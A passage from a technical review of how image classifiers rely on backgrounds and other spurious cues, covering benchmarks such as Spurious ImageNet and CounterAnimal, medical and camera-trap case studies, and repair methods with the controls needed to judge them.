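| 77.2% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 1.59 |
| 77.6% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 1.34 |
| 78.5% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 1.48 |
| 80.0% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 1.53 |

The two findings are compatible because the background is the only evidence in an empty scene. As with the cows and camels, the evidence from the object and the background multiplies. Suppose a classifier has to choose between the right class and one other class, with these invented odds.

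| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Odds from the object | 5 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| Odds from the background | 3 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Probability of the right class, matching background alone | 75% | 80% |
| Probability with object and matching background | 93.8% | 99.9% |
| Probability with object and misleading background | 62.5% | 98.0% |

The stronger classifier gets more information from the background than the weaker one, but it also gets much more from the object. It therefore loses only 2 points when the background is misleading, while the weaker one loses 31. It still uses the background, so if the object were blurred until it favored the correct class by only 2 to 1, the misleading background would make the classifier choose the wrong class.

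The relative increase in errors fits this account. For the networks trained on ImageNet, a random background raised the number of errors by 34% to 59%, with no clear trend as accuracy improved. For the five networks trained on nine classes, errors grew by a factor of 1.92 for the weakest and 2.44 for the strongest, although the accuracy gap shrank from 22 points to 13. Similarly, conflicting textures increased OpenCLIP's errors about fourfold and the diffusion classifier's about threefold, even though OpenCLIP lost far fewer points.

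Stronger classifiers therefore depend less on backgrounds by some measures but not others. They make fewer mistakes in strange scenes, which matters most to someone choosing a classifier. But a strange scene multiplies their mistakes by about as much as it does for weaker classifiers, so the gap between ordinary and strange scenes shrinks partly because stronger classifiers make fewer mistakes to begin with.

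That can't explain all of it, because average accuracy in Li's experiment was around 50%, which left plenty of room to fall, and his weaker classifiers still lost more. On the new photographs, the rank correlation between a classifier's ImageNet accuracy and the accuracy it lost was −0.80. The weakest held-out classifier lost 8.5 points and the strongest lost 4.6. However, the strongest classifiers were often trained on additional data. The five trained this way lost 4.6 points on average, compared with 7.2 for the 15 trained on ImageNet alone, so the extra training photographs may have helped as much as the better design.

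Bersch and colleagues' results for transformers suggest that the benefit levels off. When the distances came from other models' weights, accuracy fell by 14.2 points for a small vision transformer, 8.8 for a medium one and 9.4 for a large one. In these composites, as in Li's, the object spanned about half the picture or more and nothing hid it. Even strong classifiers may therefore depend more on the scene in photographs where the object is distant or half hidden.

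## Evidence from real photographs and high-stakes uses

Unedited photographs avoid the traces of cutting and pasting, but they leave other differences uncontrolled. Vultures photographed against the sky are usually flying, while those in trees are usually perched, so a classifier that does better on one group may be responding to the pose rather than the background. The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers choose the photographs.

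### Photographs with the cue but without the object

*Spurious Features Everywhere*, the source of the bird feeders that four classifiers labelled "hummingbird", looked for cues by splitting up the score that a network gives to a class. The last layer of the network multiplies each of its 2,048 activations by a weight and adds up the products. The researchers collected these products for all the training photographs of a class and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of lists varies most. The class score is then a constant plus one contribution from each direction:

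αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × [(ψ(x) − ψ̄) · vₗ]

where ψ(x) is the list of products for photograph x, ψ̄ is the class average and vₗ is direction l, scaled to length 1.

In an invented example, a network has only two products, and a photograph exceeds the class average by (2, 1), so its score is 3 above average. If the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), they contribute 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 and −0.2 × −1 = 0.2, which add up to 3. If the first direction represents bird feeders, the feeder accounts for most of the extra score.

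To see what a direction stands for, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to increase that direction's contribution. They used a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because this procedure produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network. From the 128 directions with the most variation, they kept the ten whose generated images received the highest confidence for the class. One researcher marked a direction as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class, the five training photographs with the highest contributions all showed the same thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

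A cue can be on this list even if it is uncommon. A feeder is visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one in another 15%. But hummingbird feeders appear in no other class, so they are strong evidence for "hummingbird".

For the test set, Spurious ImageNet, the researchers chose 100 of these cues and collected 75 photographs of each from OpenImages, a collection of nine million pictures. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to mislabel it. Because of this last condition, the share of photographs that fool a classifier does not estimate how often feeders fool it in ordinary use.

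The dataset is more useful for comparing classifiers. Its measure, AUC, is the chance that a random test photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random photograph of a feeder. A classifier that always ranked the hummingbirds higher would score 1.

| Model | Larger dataset used in training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC over 100 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | None | 57.4% | 0.630 |
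| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |

Training on ImageNet-21k may help because it has classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags. Still, "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected. The comparison between the first three rows is less certain because the robust ResNet50 and a smaller ConvNeXt were used to help select the photographs, while the ViT was not.

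A high AUC doesn't mean that the classifier labels feeders correctly. If it gave every photograph of a hummingbird a 95% probability of "hummingbird" and every photograph of an empty feeder 80%, its AUC would be 1, but it would still label every feeder a hummingbird. An empty feeder has no correct label among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so "hummingbird" may be a reasonable prediction. The photographs of bees on feeders are better evidence of a harmful error, because the classifiers labeled them "hummingbird" even though "bee" is one of the classes.

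*From What to How* (2025) used 50 of these cues to test CLIP, along with others it found in CLIP itself. CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and larger versions did better. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with writing in the picture. The result on spurious correlations may partly reflect the choice of cues, since the 50 came from a search for the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers.

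### Sorting photographs by the strength of the cue

Spurious ImageNet tests whether a cue is enough to produce a label, but not how much a classifier's accuracy drops when the object is present and the cue is missing. To measure that drop, *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sorted each class's photographs by how strongly they showed the class's spurious cues.

They also used a robust network but examined its individual activations. For each ImageNet class, they took the five activations that contributed most to the class score, and people judged from example photographs and heat maps whether each responded to the object or to something else. Of the 5,000 class-activation pairs, 630 were spurious, and these involved 357 classes. For example, an activation that responds to flowers was spurious for "monarch butterfly" but not for "daisy".

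The spuriosity of photograph x for a class is

average over the class's spurious activations i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where rᵢ(x) is the activation and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. If a class has two such activations and a photograph is 2 standard deviations above the mean on one and 0.5 below it on the other, its spuriosity is 0.75. For "otter", the photographs at the top of the ranking show water and those at the bottom show otters on land.

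Moayeri and colleagues then measured each model's accuracy on the ten validation photographs at each end of each class's ranking. The difference between the two accuracies is the spurious gap. All 89 models they tested did worse when the cues were weak, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. They describe CLIP inconsistently, as the most biased in the introduction and as exceptionally robust in a later section.

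The gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and models tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data matters more than the type of network. That is plausible, but every model was tested on the same ten photographs at each end. With an accuracy around 70%, the gap for one class could easily be off by 20 points by chance, and a few blurred photographs of otters on land would widen the otter gap for all 89 models, making them look more alike. The average gap over 357 classes is much more reliable.

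In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was negative, so models did better without the cue. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower when the cue, the body of a car, was strong. A photograph of a whole car is better evidence for one of ImageNet's car classes than for "car wheel". Nearly two thirds of the spurious activations were part of the object for another class. Some of these photographs also had the wrong label or showed several objects. A large negative gap may therefore be due to faulty labels rather than reliance on the scene.

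### CounterAnimal

To test the effect of background directly, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, gathered animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They discarded unclear pictures, labelled the backgrounds by hand and found 45 classes in which one version of CLIP was more accurate on one background than on another. For each class, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. The dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

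| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

These figures are exaggerated because they come from the version of CLIP that Wang and colleagues used to choose the groups. They kept a class if the difference exceeded five points, and with about 150 photographs in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Other versions of CLIP are a fairer test, and their accuracy also fell, by 9 to 24 points, so the groups differ in something that affects CLIP in general.

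Wang and colleagues also report that networks trained on ImageNet are more robust to these background changes than CLIP. The difference is small for models that do equally well on the easy photographs.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ResNet50, trained on ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
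| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Even that small difference could come from the selection, because Wang and colleagues looked for backgrounds that trouble CLIP. If they had used a ResNet50 to choose the backgrounds, the ResNet50 might have come out worse. The CLIP test with cues from ImageNet classifiers leans the other way, since each test favours the kind of model whose weaknesses were not used to design it. Together, the two tests suggest that CLIP and ImageNet classifiers have partly different biases, which would make sense because they learned from different photographs.

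Larger versions of CLIP lost fewer points. Among those trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/16 lost 20.0 points, while the largest, ViT-bigG, lost 10.6. But the hard backgrounds increased errors by about 75% for ViT-B/16 and 85% for ViT-bigG, much as random backgrounds did in the composites of Xiao and colleagues. Training on more photographs made little difference by itself, but carefully filtered collections helped.

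*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) turned CounterAnimal into a harder test. A classifier is trained to separate two similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, using photographs in which each animal always appears on its own background. It is then tested on a set that includes photographs with the backgrounds swapped. In the training photographs, the animal and the background predict the label equally well, so the test measures what the classifier had learned beforehand.

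### Are CounterAnimal's errors due to the background?

In *Concept Regions Matter* (November 2025), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi argue that most errors on CounterAnimal have causes other than the background. They divide a picture into groups of similar patches, prevent CLIP from using one group at a time, and measure how far the picture's match with the predicted class falls. These drops form a heat map. If the map overlaps more with the background than with the object, they count a wrong answer as background-driven.

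The version of CLIP they tested misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.23% and 7.26% of these errors, respectively, were background-driven, or about 2.0% of all the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. By this count, the background explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that flamingos in the two groups have different poses.

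Their method probably underestimates the effect of the background. When two species look alike, the classifier gives them nearly equal scores based on the animal itself, so a small contribution from the background can change the prediction. If this made it label a jaguar "cheetah", the heat map for "cheetah" would still fall mostly on the animal, and the error would count as a confusion between species. A better test would check which areas raise the score for "cheetah" above the score for "jaguar". The 1.4 points is therefore a lower estimate of the background's effect, and the drop on CounterAnimal is an upper estimate.

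Agarwal and colleagues then went back to edited images, which they could control more closely. They took photographs of 33 kinds of object and used an image generator to give each photograph 20 new backgrounds, for a total of 33,000 pictures. CLIP's accuracy was an average of 23.8 points lower on these pictures than on the original photographs.

They also recorded which classes CLIP predicted most often for each background. Their most convincing example is railway tracks, for which these classes were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". Electric locomotives were among the 33 objects, but bullet trains and freight cars were not. For deserts, CLIP predicted "Arabian camel", but camels were also among the objects, so some of those predictions were correct. The paper does not report how often CLIP gave these answers, and the generator may sometimes have drawn a train on the tracks.

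In another example, CLIP recognised an elephant on railway tracks but called it a freight car after the researchers made it smaller in the frame. For many versions of CLIP, shrinking the object roughly doubled the share of errors driven by the background across the whole set. This matches the earlier calculation, where the scene matters most when the object is hard to make out. It also adds to the concern that Amjad and colleagues' neural network for railways may rely on platforms, since a train has to detect people from far away, when they appear small.

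### Labels with and without their usual companions

In multi-label photographs, the missing context can be another labelled object. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives skis as an example. In COCO-Stuff, a version of MS-COCO with extra labels, skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in only 29.

To find the labels most affected, they trained a network and compared its average predictions with and without each possible companion:

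bias(b, z) = average probability of b in images with b and z / average probability of b in images with b but not z

If the network gives "skis" an average probability of 0.8 when a person is present and 0.2 when nobody is, the bias is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The measure is directional, because the presence of people may raise the probability of skis without skis raising the probability of people. In each dataset, Singh and colleagues kept the 20 pairs with the highest bias among those whose labels appeared together often enough.

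Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch and obtained similar results for the ordinary network.

| Dataset and measure | With companion, original and repeat | Without companion, original and repeat |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff, average precision | 66.2 and 65.0 | 24.5 and 23.9 |
| Animals with Attributes, average precision | 72.2 and 69.0 | 19.4 and 19.5 |
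| DeepFashion, top-three recall | 17.8 and 19.2 | 4.9 and 5.6 |

The first two rows exaggerate the effect. Average precision ranks all the test images by their probability for a label and measures how many of those near the top have it, so it depends on how common the label is. According to Kim and colleagues, the COCO-Stuff test set has 984 images of skis with a person, 9 of skis without one, and 39,511 with no skis. Suppose the network recognises skis equally well with and without a person, so that half the images in each group score higher than all but 50 of the images with no skis. At that point, the precision is 492/542, or 91%, for skis with a person. For skis without a person it is about 8%, because there are so few of those images.

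Recall does not have this problem because it is calculated only from images that have the label, so the DeepFashion result is the cleanest of the three. Recall there fell by more than two thirds when the feature that usually appears with the label was missing. However, the DeepFashion labels are features of clothing, such as "striped", rather than objects in a scene.

The photographs may also differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards without riders appear from a wider range of viewpoints. The 20 pairs are the worst cases by design, so the figures don't describe a typical label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers dropped by 69.1% when the photograph had no baby in it, but this example isn't typical either, because the researchers found it by searching for the largest differences.

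### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Errors on skis and pacifiers are mostly harmless, but the same kind of error could matter in wildlife surveys, medicine and services that describe people or their homes. The best-known studies in these areas counted wrong answers but did not track the consequences for people, so they provide evidence only of a risk of harm.

Ecologists use camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when something moves. Pictures from the same camera have nearly the same background, so a classifier can learn which species usually visit each site. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites.

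| What the network received | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removed most of the background and more than halved the errors at both familiar and new sites. But the error at new sites was still more than twice that at familiar ones, so the background can't be the only cause. Cameras also differ in angle, lighting and distance from the animals, and a crop still contains some background around the animal.

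This was a research system. In practice, the likely harm would be a wrong estimate of an area's animal population, which could mislead conservation work. The experiment did not measure whether any survey had made this error.

### Marks and devices in medical images

Medical images have little scenery, but they can contain other non-target cues. *Spurious Features Everywhere* cites a pneumonia detector that did badly at other hospitals because it had learned to identify where its training images came from. The example comes from *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018).

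Researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks an image with pneumonia above one without, was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Pneumonia was so much more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH images that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks could identify where an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and heat maps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. These results show that the pneumonia network's high score on familiar hospitals was poor evidence that it could recognise pneumonia. They don't prove how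 much the network relied on the hospital, since patients in Indiana may have differed in other ways.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reported a similar problem in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. Networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on markers and on the patient's position, and did much worse on images from other hospitals. Like the pneumonia network, these were built for research.

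A classifier can also rely on a treatment device visible in the image. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) separated images of collapsed lungs by whether the patient had a drain. A network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The patients without a drain are the ones who may still need a diagnosis, so the overall figure hides the most important failure. Severity could also explain part of the difference, because a large collapse is easier to see and more likely to need a drain.

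The strongest medical case involves a melanoma classifier that was already on the market and approved as a medical device in Europe. Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with purple ink before removing them. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network for Melanoma Recognition* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested the classifier on images of the same 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink.

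| Version of the image | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 90 of 107 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 49 of 107 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 104 of 107 |

The moles are the same in every row, so the comparison clearly shows that the classifier relies on the ink. Ink added 41 false alarms, each of which could have led to an unnecessary operation in a clinic. But the researchers worked from a set of images and did not report any such operations.

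The methods that look for unnamed cues would be more useful here than a change of background, because the hospital's marker, the chest drain and the ink are not background scenes. Replacing everything outside the patient's body would remove the marker but leave the drain and the ink.

### Gender and household objects

In photographs of people, an activity or a place can be correlated with gender. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied a network that labels the activity in a photograph and the people taking part. Women made up 67% of the cooks in the training photographs but 84% of the cooks in the network's predictions.

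A network could exaggerate in this way by relying on the kitchen whenever the person is hard to see. If it recognised the cook's gender in half the photographs and answered "woman" in the rest, about 84% of its answers would be "woman". The published figures fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by changing the scene or hiding the person. The network was also a research model.

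Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, found cues to gender almost everywhere in MS-COCO and another large collection, even in the average colour of a photograph. Some cues come from clothing rather than the scene. In a collection of face photographs, Moayeri and colleagues found that a network had linked suits and ties with "male" and pink with "female". In the CelebA photographs, they found a link between hair colour and skin colour that could cause errors for blond people with brown skin, though they did not measure how often these errors occurred.

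Household objects are harder to classify because both the objects and their surroundings vary from place to place. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested commercial services, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world with known incomes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with monthly incomes below $50 than for those with monthly incomes above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points higher for objects in the United States than for those in Somalia or Burkina Faso.

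This gap comes partly from the scene, such as a toothbrush that isn't in a bathroom, and partly from the object itself, since soap may be a bar in one home and a pump bottle in another. A classifier that has only learned pump bottles would miss the bar against any background, so the gap is evidence of dataset bias, but that bias does not necessarily come from an environmental concept. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to photograph the same bar of soap in both homes. The services were in public use when DeVries and colleagues tested them, but the study measured their accuracy and did not identify anyone harmed by the errors.

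## What repairing a classifier shows about its use of the scene

If developers suppress a scene concept and accuracy on mismatched images rises, the classifier had probably relied on that concept. The inference is strongest when nothing else in the network changes. But most repairs involve new training, which can raise accuracy for other reasons.

### Repairs without new training

SpuFix, a method from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, changes the class scores of a finished network. It subtracts the contributions αₗ(x) of the directions that the researchers had marked as spurious, such as the one for bird feeders, when these contributions are positive:

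new score = old score − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

where the sum covers the spurious directions of the class. In the invented example of a "hummingbird" score 3 above average, the feeder contributed 2.8, so SpuFix would leave only 0.2. It does not correct negative contributions, so a hummingbird photographed without a feeder may still get a lower score for lacking one.

The researchers tested SpuFix on Spurious ImageNet, whose photographs show the cue without the object, so they could not report worst-group accuracy. Classifiers became better at ranking photographs of hummingbirds above photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and their ImageNet accuracy changed little. Since the weights and the photographs stayed the same, the improvement is direct evidence that the subtracted contributions had caused some of the errors.

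Removing a concept is particularly easy in a concept bottleneck model, which first scores a photograph for a set of concepts and then chooses a class from those scores alone. A person can read the list of concepts and set any concept's weight to zero. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six computer science students to remove concepts unrelated to the task, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. They used two models, PIP-Net, which represents concepts as typical image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, which uses CLIP to score concepts described in words.

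| Waterbirds | PIP-Net, average | PIP-Net, worst group | Post-hoc CBM, average | Post-hoc CBM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.3% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 92.6% | 74.4% | 61.2% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 92.4% | 72.5% | 66.9% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 93.7% | 79.4% | 73.6% | 51.9% |

Removal alone raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points, about as much as the results varied between runs, but lowered Post-hoc CBM's by 12 points. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that accuracy fell because Post-hoc CBM had relied so heavily on the background that it had made little use of the concepts describing the birds. A rise in accuracy after removal is evidence that a model relied on the background, but accuracy may also fall in a model that did.

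### Retraining after removal

Ordinary retraining can help the model learn better concepts, but it uses the same biased photographs. After the students removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest" from Post-hoc CBM, retraining gave new weight to "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

Enouen and Galhotra's own method, CBDebug, changes the training data so that the removed concepts no longer predict the label. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If this classifier gives a photograph a probability η of coming from the shuffled set, the photograph's weight in retraining is

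u = η / (1 − η)

With a perfect classifier, a photograph's weight is the number of photographs with the same combination of bird and background that we would expect if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. The Waterbirds dataset has 56 training images of waterbirds on land but would have about 825 if bird and background were unrelated, so each would get a weight of about 15. Images of waterbirds on water would each get a weight of about 0.27.

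A few photographs with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters photographs with low weights. It adds pictures of the removed concepts, such as a patch of bamboo in a photograph of a duck on a lake, and keeps the label the same.

The CBDebug model and the ordinarily retrained model lost the same concepts, and both received further training. CBDebug's worst-group accuracy was still 6.9 points higher for PIP-Net and 18.7 points higher for Post-hoc CBM, so extra training can't explain the whole improvement. However, Enouen and Galhotra caution readers that the Post-hoc CBM results varied greatly between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

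### Searching for unstable concepts

Someone has to choose the concepts for CBDebug. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) presents DISC, which searches for concepts whose link to the label varies across subsets of the training data. A cat's shape should help to identify cats in any subset, but a bed helps only in subsets where cats are often photographed on beds.

DISC sorts the photographs of each class into clusters and combines clusters from different classes into subsets. For each subset, it calculates how the weights in the network's last layer would have to change to reduce the loss. It then measures how far this change points along the concept vector for, say, "bed". The concept's sensitivity is the variance of these measurements:

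S = Var(v · M₁, v · M₂, …, v · Mₖ)

where v is the concept vector and Mⱼ is the change for the relevant class in subset j. If the four values for "bed" were 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, its sensitivity would be 0.125. If those for "cat's ears" were 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, it would be 0.0025. A bed in every cat photograph could escape detection because its link to the label would never vary, a limit that Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

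After finding that beds are linked to cats, DISC blends pictures of beds into photographs of dogs and keeps the label "dog". It updates the sensitivities throughout training. The table compares DISC with standard training on Waterbirds and MetaShift. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which the training cats appear with sofas and beds, and the training dogs with benches and bikes.

| Dataset | Average, standard | Average, DISC | Worst group, standard | Worst group, DISC |
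|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 72.9% | 75.5% | 62.1% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.8% | 63.7% | 88.7% |

On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues used DISC and also gave the rare groups extra weight, so the gain doesn't come from DISC alone. The extra weight by itself raised worst-group accuracy to 76.2%.

A repair can also succeed without identifying the right concept. When Wu and colleagues removed "sofa" and "bed" from the candidate concepts for MetaShift, DISC selected "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley" instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2%. Blending in fireplaces can evidently reduce reliance on beds, perhaps because the generated pictures show similar rooms. The improvement shows that something in these pictures mattered, but not that the classifier had used fireplaces.

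### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Replacing whole backgrounds avoids the need to name a concept. AutoBackSwap, the method in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), uses a small network trained to separate object from background. For Waterbirds, one person spent just over four hours marking which squares of a 16 by 16 grid contained the bird in 287 images. The network then marked the bird's squares across the whole training set.

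A second network fills the hole left by each bird. During training, the program resizes, rotates and moves a bird and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. Both classes therefore appear on both land and water, so the background no longer helps predict the label.

| Dataset | Average, standard | Average, AutoBackSwap | Worst group, standard | Worst group, AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
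| Waterbirds | 93.6% | 95.0% | 74.9% | Over 92.7% |
| Waterbirds, matched training images only | 68.4% | 95.1% | 33.4% | 92.2% |
| Spawrious, hardest version | 74.9% | 85.7% | 51.3% | 64.3% |
| Spurious Vehicles | 37.9% | 95.3% | 9.5% | 87.2% |

These averages count all test images equally, unlike the weighted averages of Sagawa and colleagues. The second row is the most striking because the method succeeded even though no training image broke the link between bird and background. Methods that give extra weight to such images cannot be used here.

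The results may not fully apply to ordinary photographs. Waterbirds images are composites, so AutoBackSwap produces training images much like the test images. Spawrious (dogs) and Spurious Vehicles are also synthetic. Realistic filling seems to matter less, since filling each hole with the image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only about 2 points.

### Penalising the background in the loss

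Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, leave the photographs alone and change the loss. The last convolutional layer of their network divides the picture into a grid. For each square, they calculate C, the amount by which it raises the score of the correct class over a competing class. With two classes, ordinary cross-entropy is

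L = log(1 + exp(−Σ C))

where the sum covers all the squares. The new loss, CR-CE, keeps −C for squares that contain the object but uses +|C| for the background:

L = log(1 + exp(−Σ_object C + Σ_background |C|))

Suppose the bird contributes 2 in favour of "waterbird" and a single square of water contributes 1. The ordinary loss is 0.05 and would rise to 0.13 if the network stopped using the water, so training encourages the network to use it. Under CR-CE, the loss is 0.31 and would fall to 0.13 if the network stopped using the water, so training encourages the network to ignore it.

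The method needs an outline of the object during training but not afterwards. These are the results for a ResNet50 with a 14 by 14 grid:

| Dataset | Matched, standard | Matched, CR-CE | Mismatched, standard | Mismatched, CR-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, matched training images only | 98.5% | 94.4% | 38.4% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet, tested with replaced backgrounds | 82.3% | 81.3% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

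Setpal and Liu report accuracy on mismatched images, not on the worst group, where it could be lower. They also trained a network on birds with the background erased. It reached only 64.4% accuracy on mismatched images, and because it never saw a background in training, it had no opportunity to learn to ignore one.

CR-CE also reduced the background's share of the contributions on Waterbirds from 59% to 10%, but this is weak evidence that the network relies less on the background, because the loss directly penalises those contributions. A better check used Hard-ImageNet, which contains 15 ImageNet classes with strong background cues. When the object was covered in grey, the standard network still identified its class 81% of the time, compared with 37% for the CR-CE network. The silhouette may account for some of the remaining accuracy. The network may also still use the background, because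 each square in a late layer receives information from surrounding parts of the picture. On Waterbirds, for example, the network can use the water through a square that contains the bird, and the loss does not penalise this.

### Which controls would isolate the scene

A repaired classifier may do better on mismatched images because it uses the scene less, or because the new training taught it more about the object. Altered images add variety and can reduce memorisation, and a penalty can also reduce memorisation. The researchers partly tested for this by comparing their repairs with more general changes to training.

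| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Standard | General change | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBDebug with PIP-Net | 71.9% | 72.5% (ordinary retraining) | 79.4% |
| DISC | 63.7% | 76.4% (ordinary image alterations) | 88.7% |
| AutoBackSwap | 74.9% | 74.3% (heavy image alterations) | Over 92.7% |
| AutoBackSwap, matched training images only | 33.4% | 15.9% (heavy image alterations) | 92.2% |

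General alterations produced about half of DISC's gain but none of AutoBackSwap's. The two teams used different alterations, so each repair needs its own control.

The best control would repeat the repair while leaving the link between scene and label intact. For AutoBackSwap, this means cutting out each bird, resizing and rotating it as before, and pasting it onto a different background of its usual type. If worst-group accuracy rose as much as it did with the original repair, the added variety in the images would explain the gain. Roder and Schweighofer compared several ways of choosing backgrounds, but all of them broke the link. For CR-CE, researchers could apply the penalty to random regions the same size as the background.

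Wu and colleagues ran this kind of control for DISC. They blended in randomly chosen concepts and found that choosing concepts by sensitivity worked better. This supports the claim that the particular concepts mattered, although the random choices would sometimes have included spurious concepts.

Accuracy on matched images also helps show why a repair worked. Learning more about the object should improve accuracy on both matched and mismatched images, whereas using the scene less should improve it on mismatched images and may reduce it on matched ones. On Waterbirds, CR-CE's accuracy rose 41 points on mismatched images and fell 4 points on matched ones, which is hard to explain by better bird recognition alone.

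### Reducing one shortcut can increase another

A repair can also stop a classifier from relying on one cue but leave it dependent on another. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* tests this with UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which classifiers must tell city cars from country cars. Each image shows a car against a background, with a second object beside it, such as a traffic sign or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

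Several repairs made networks rely less on one cue, either the background or a second object, but more on the other. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, made networks depend less on the second object but more on the background. Methods that used labels for only one of the cues also tended to shift reliance to the other.

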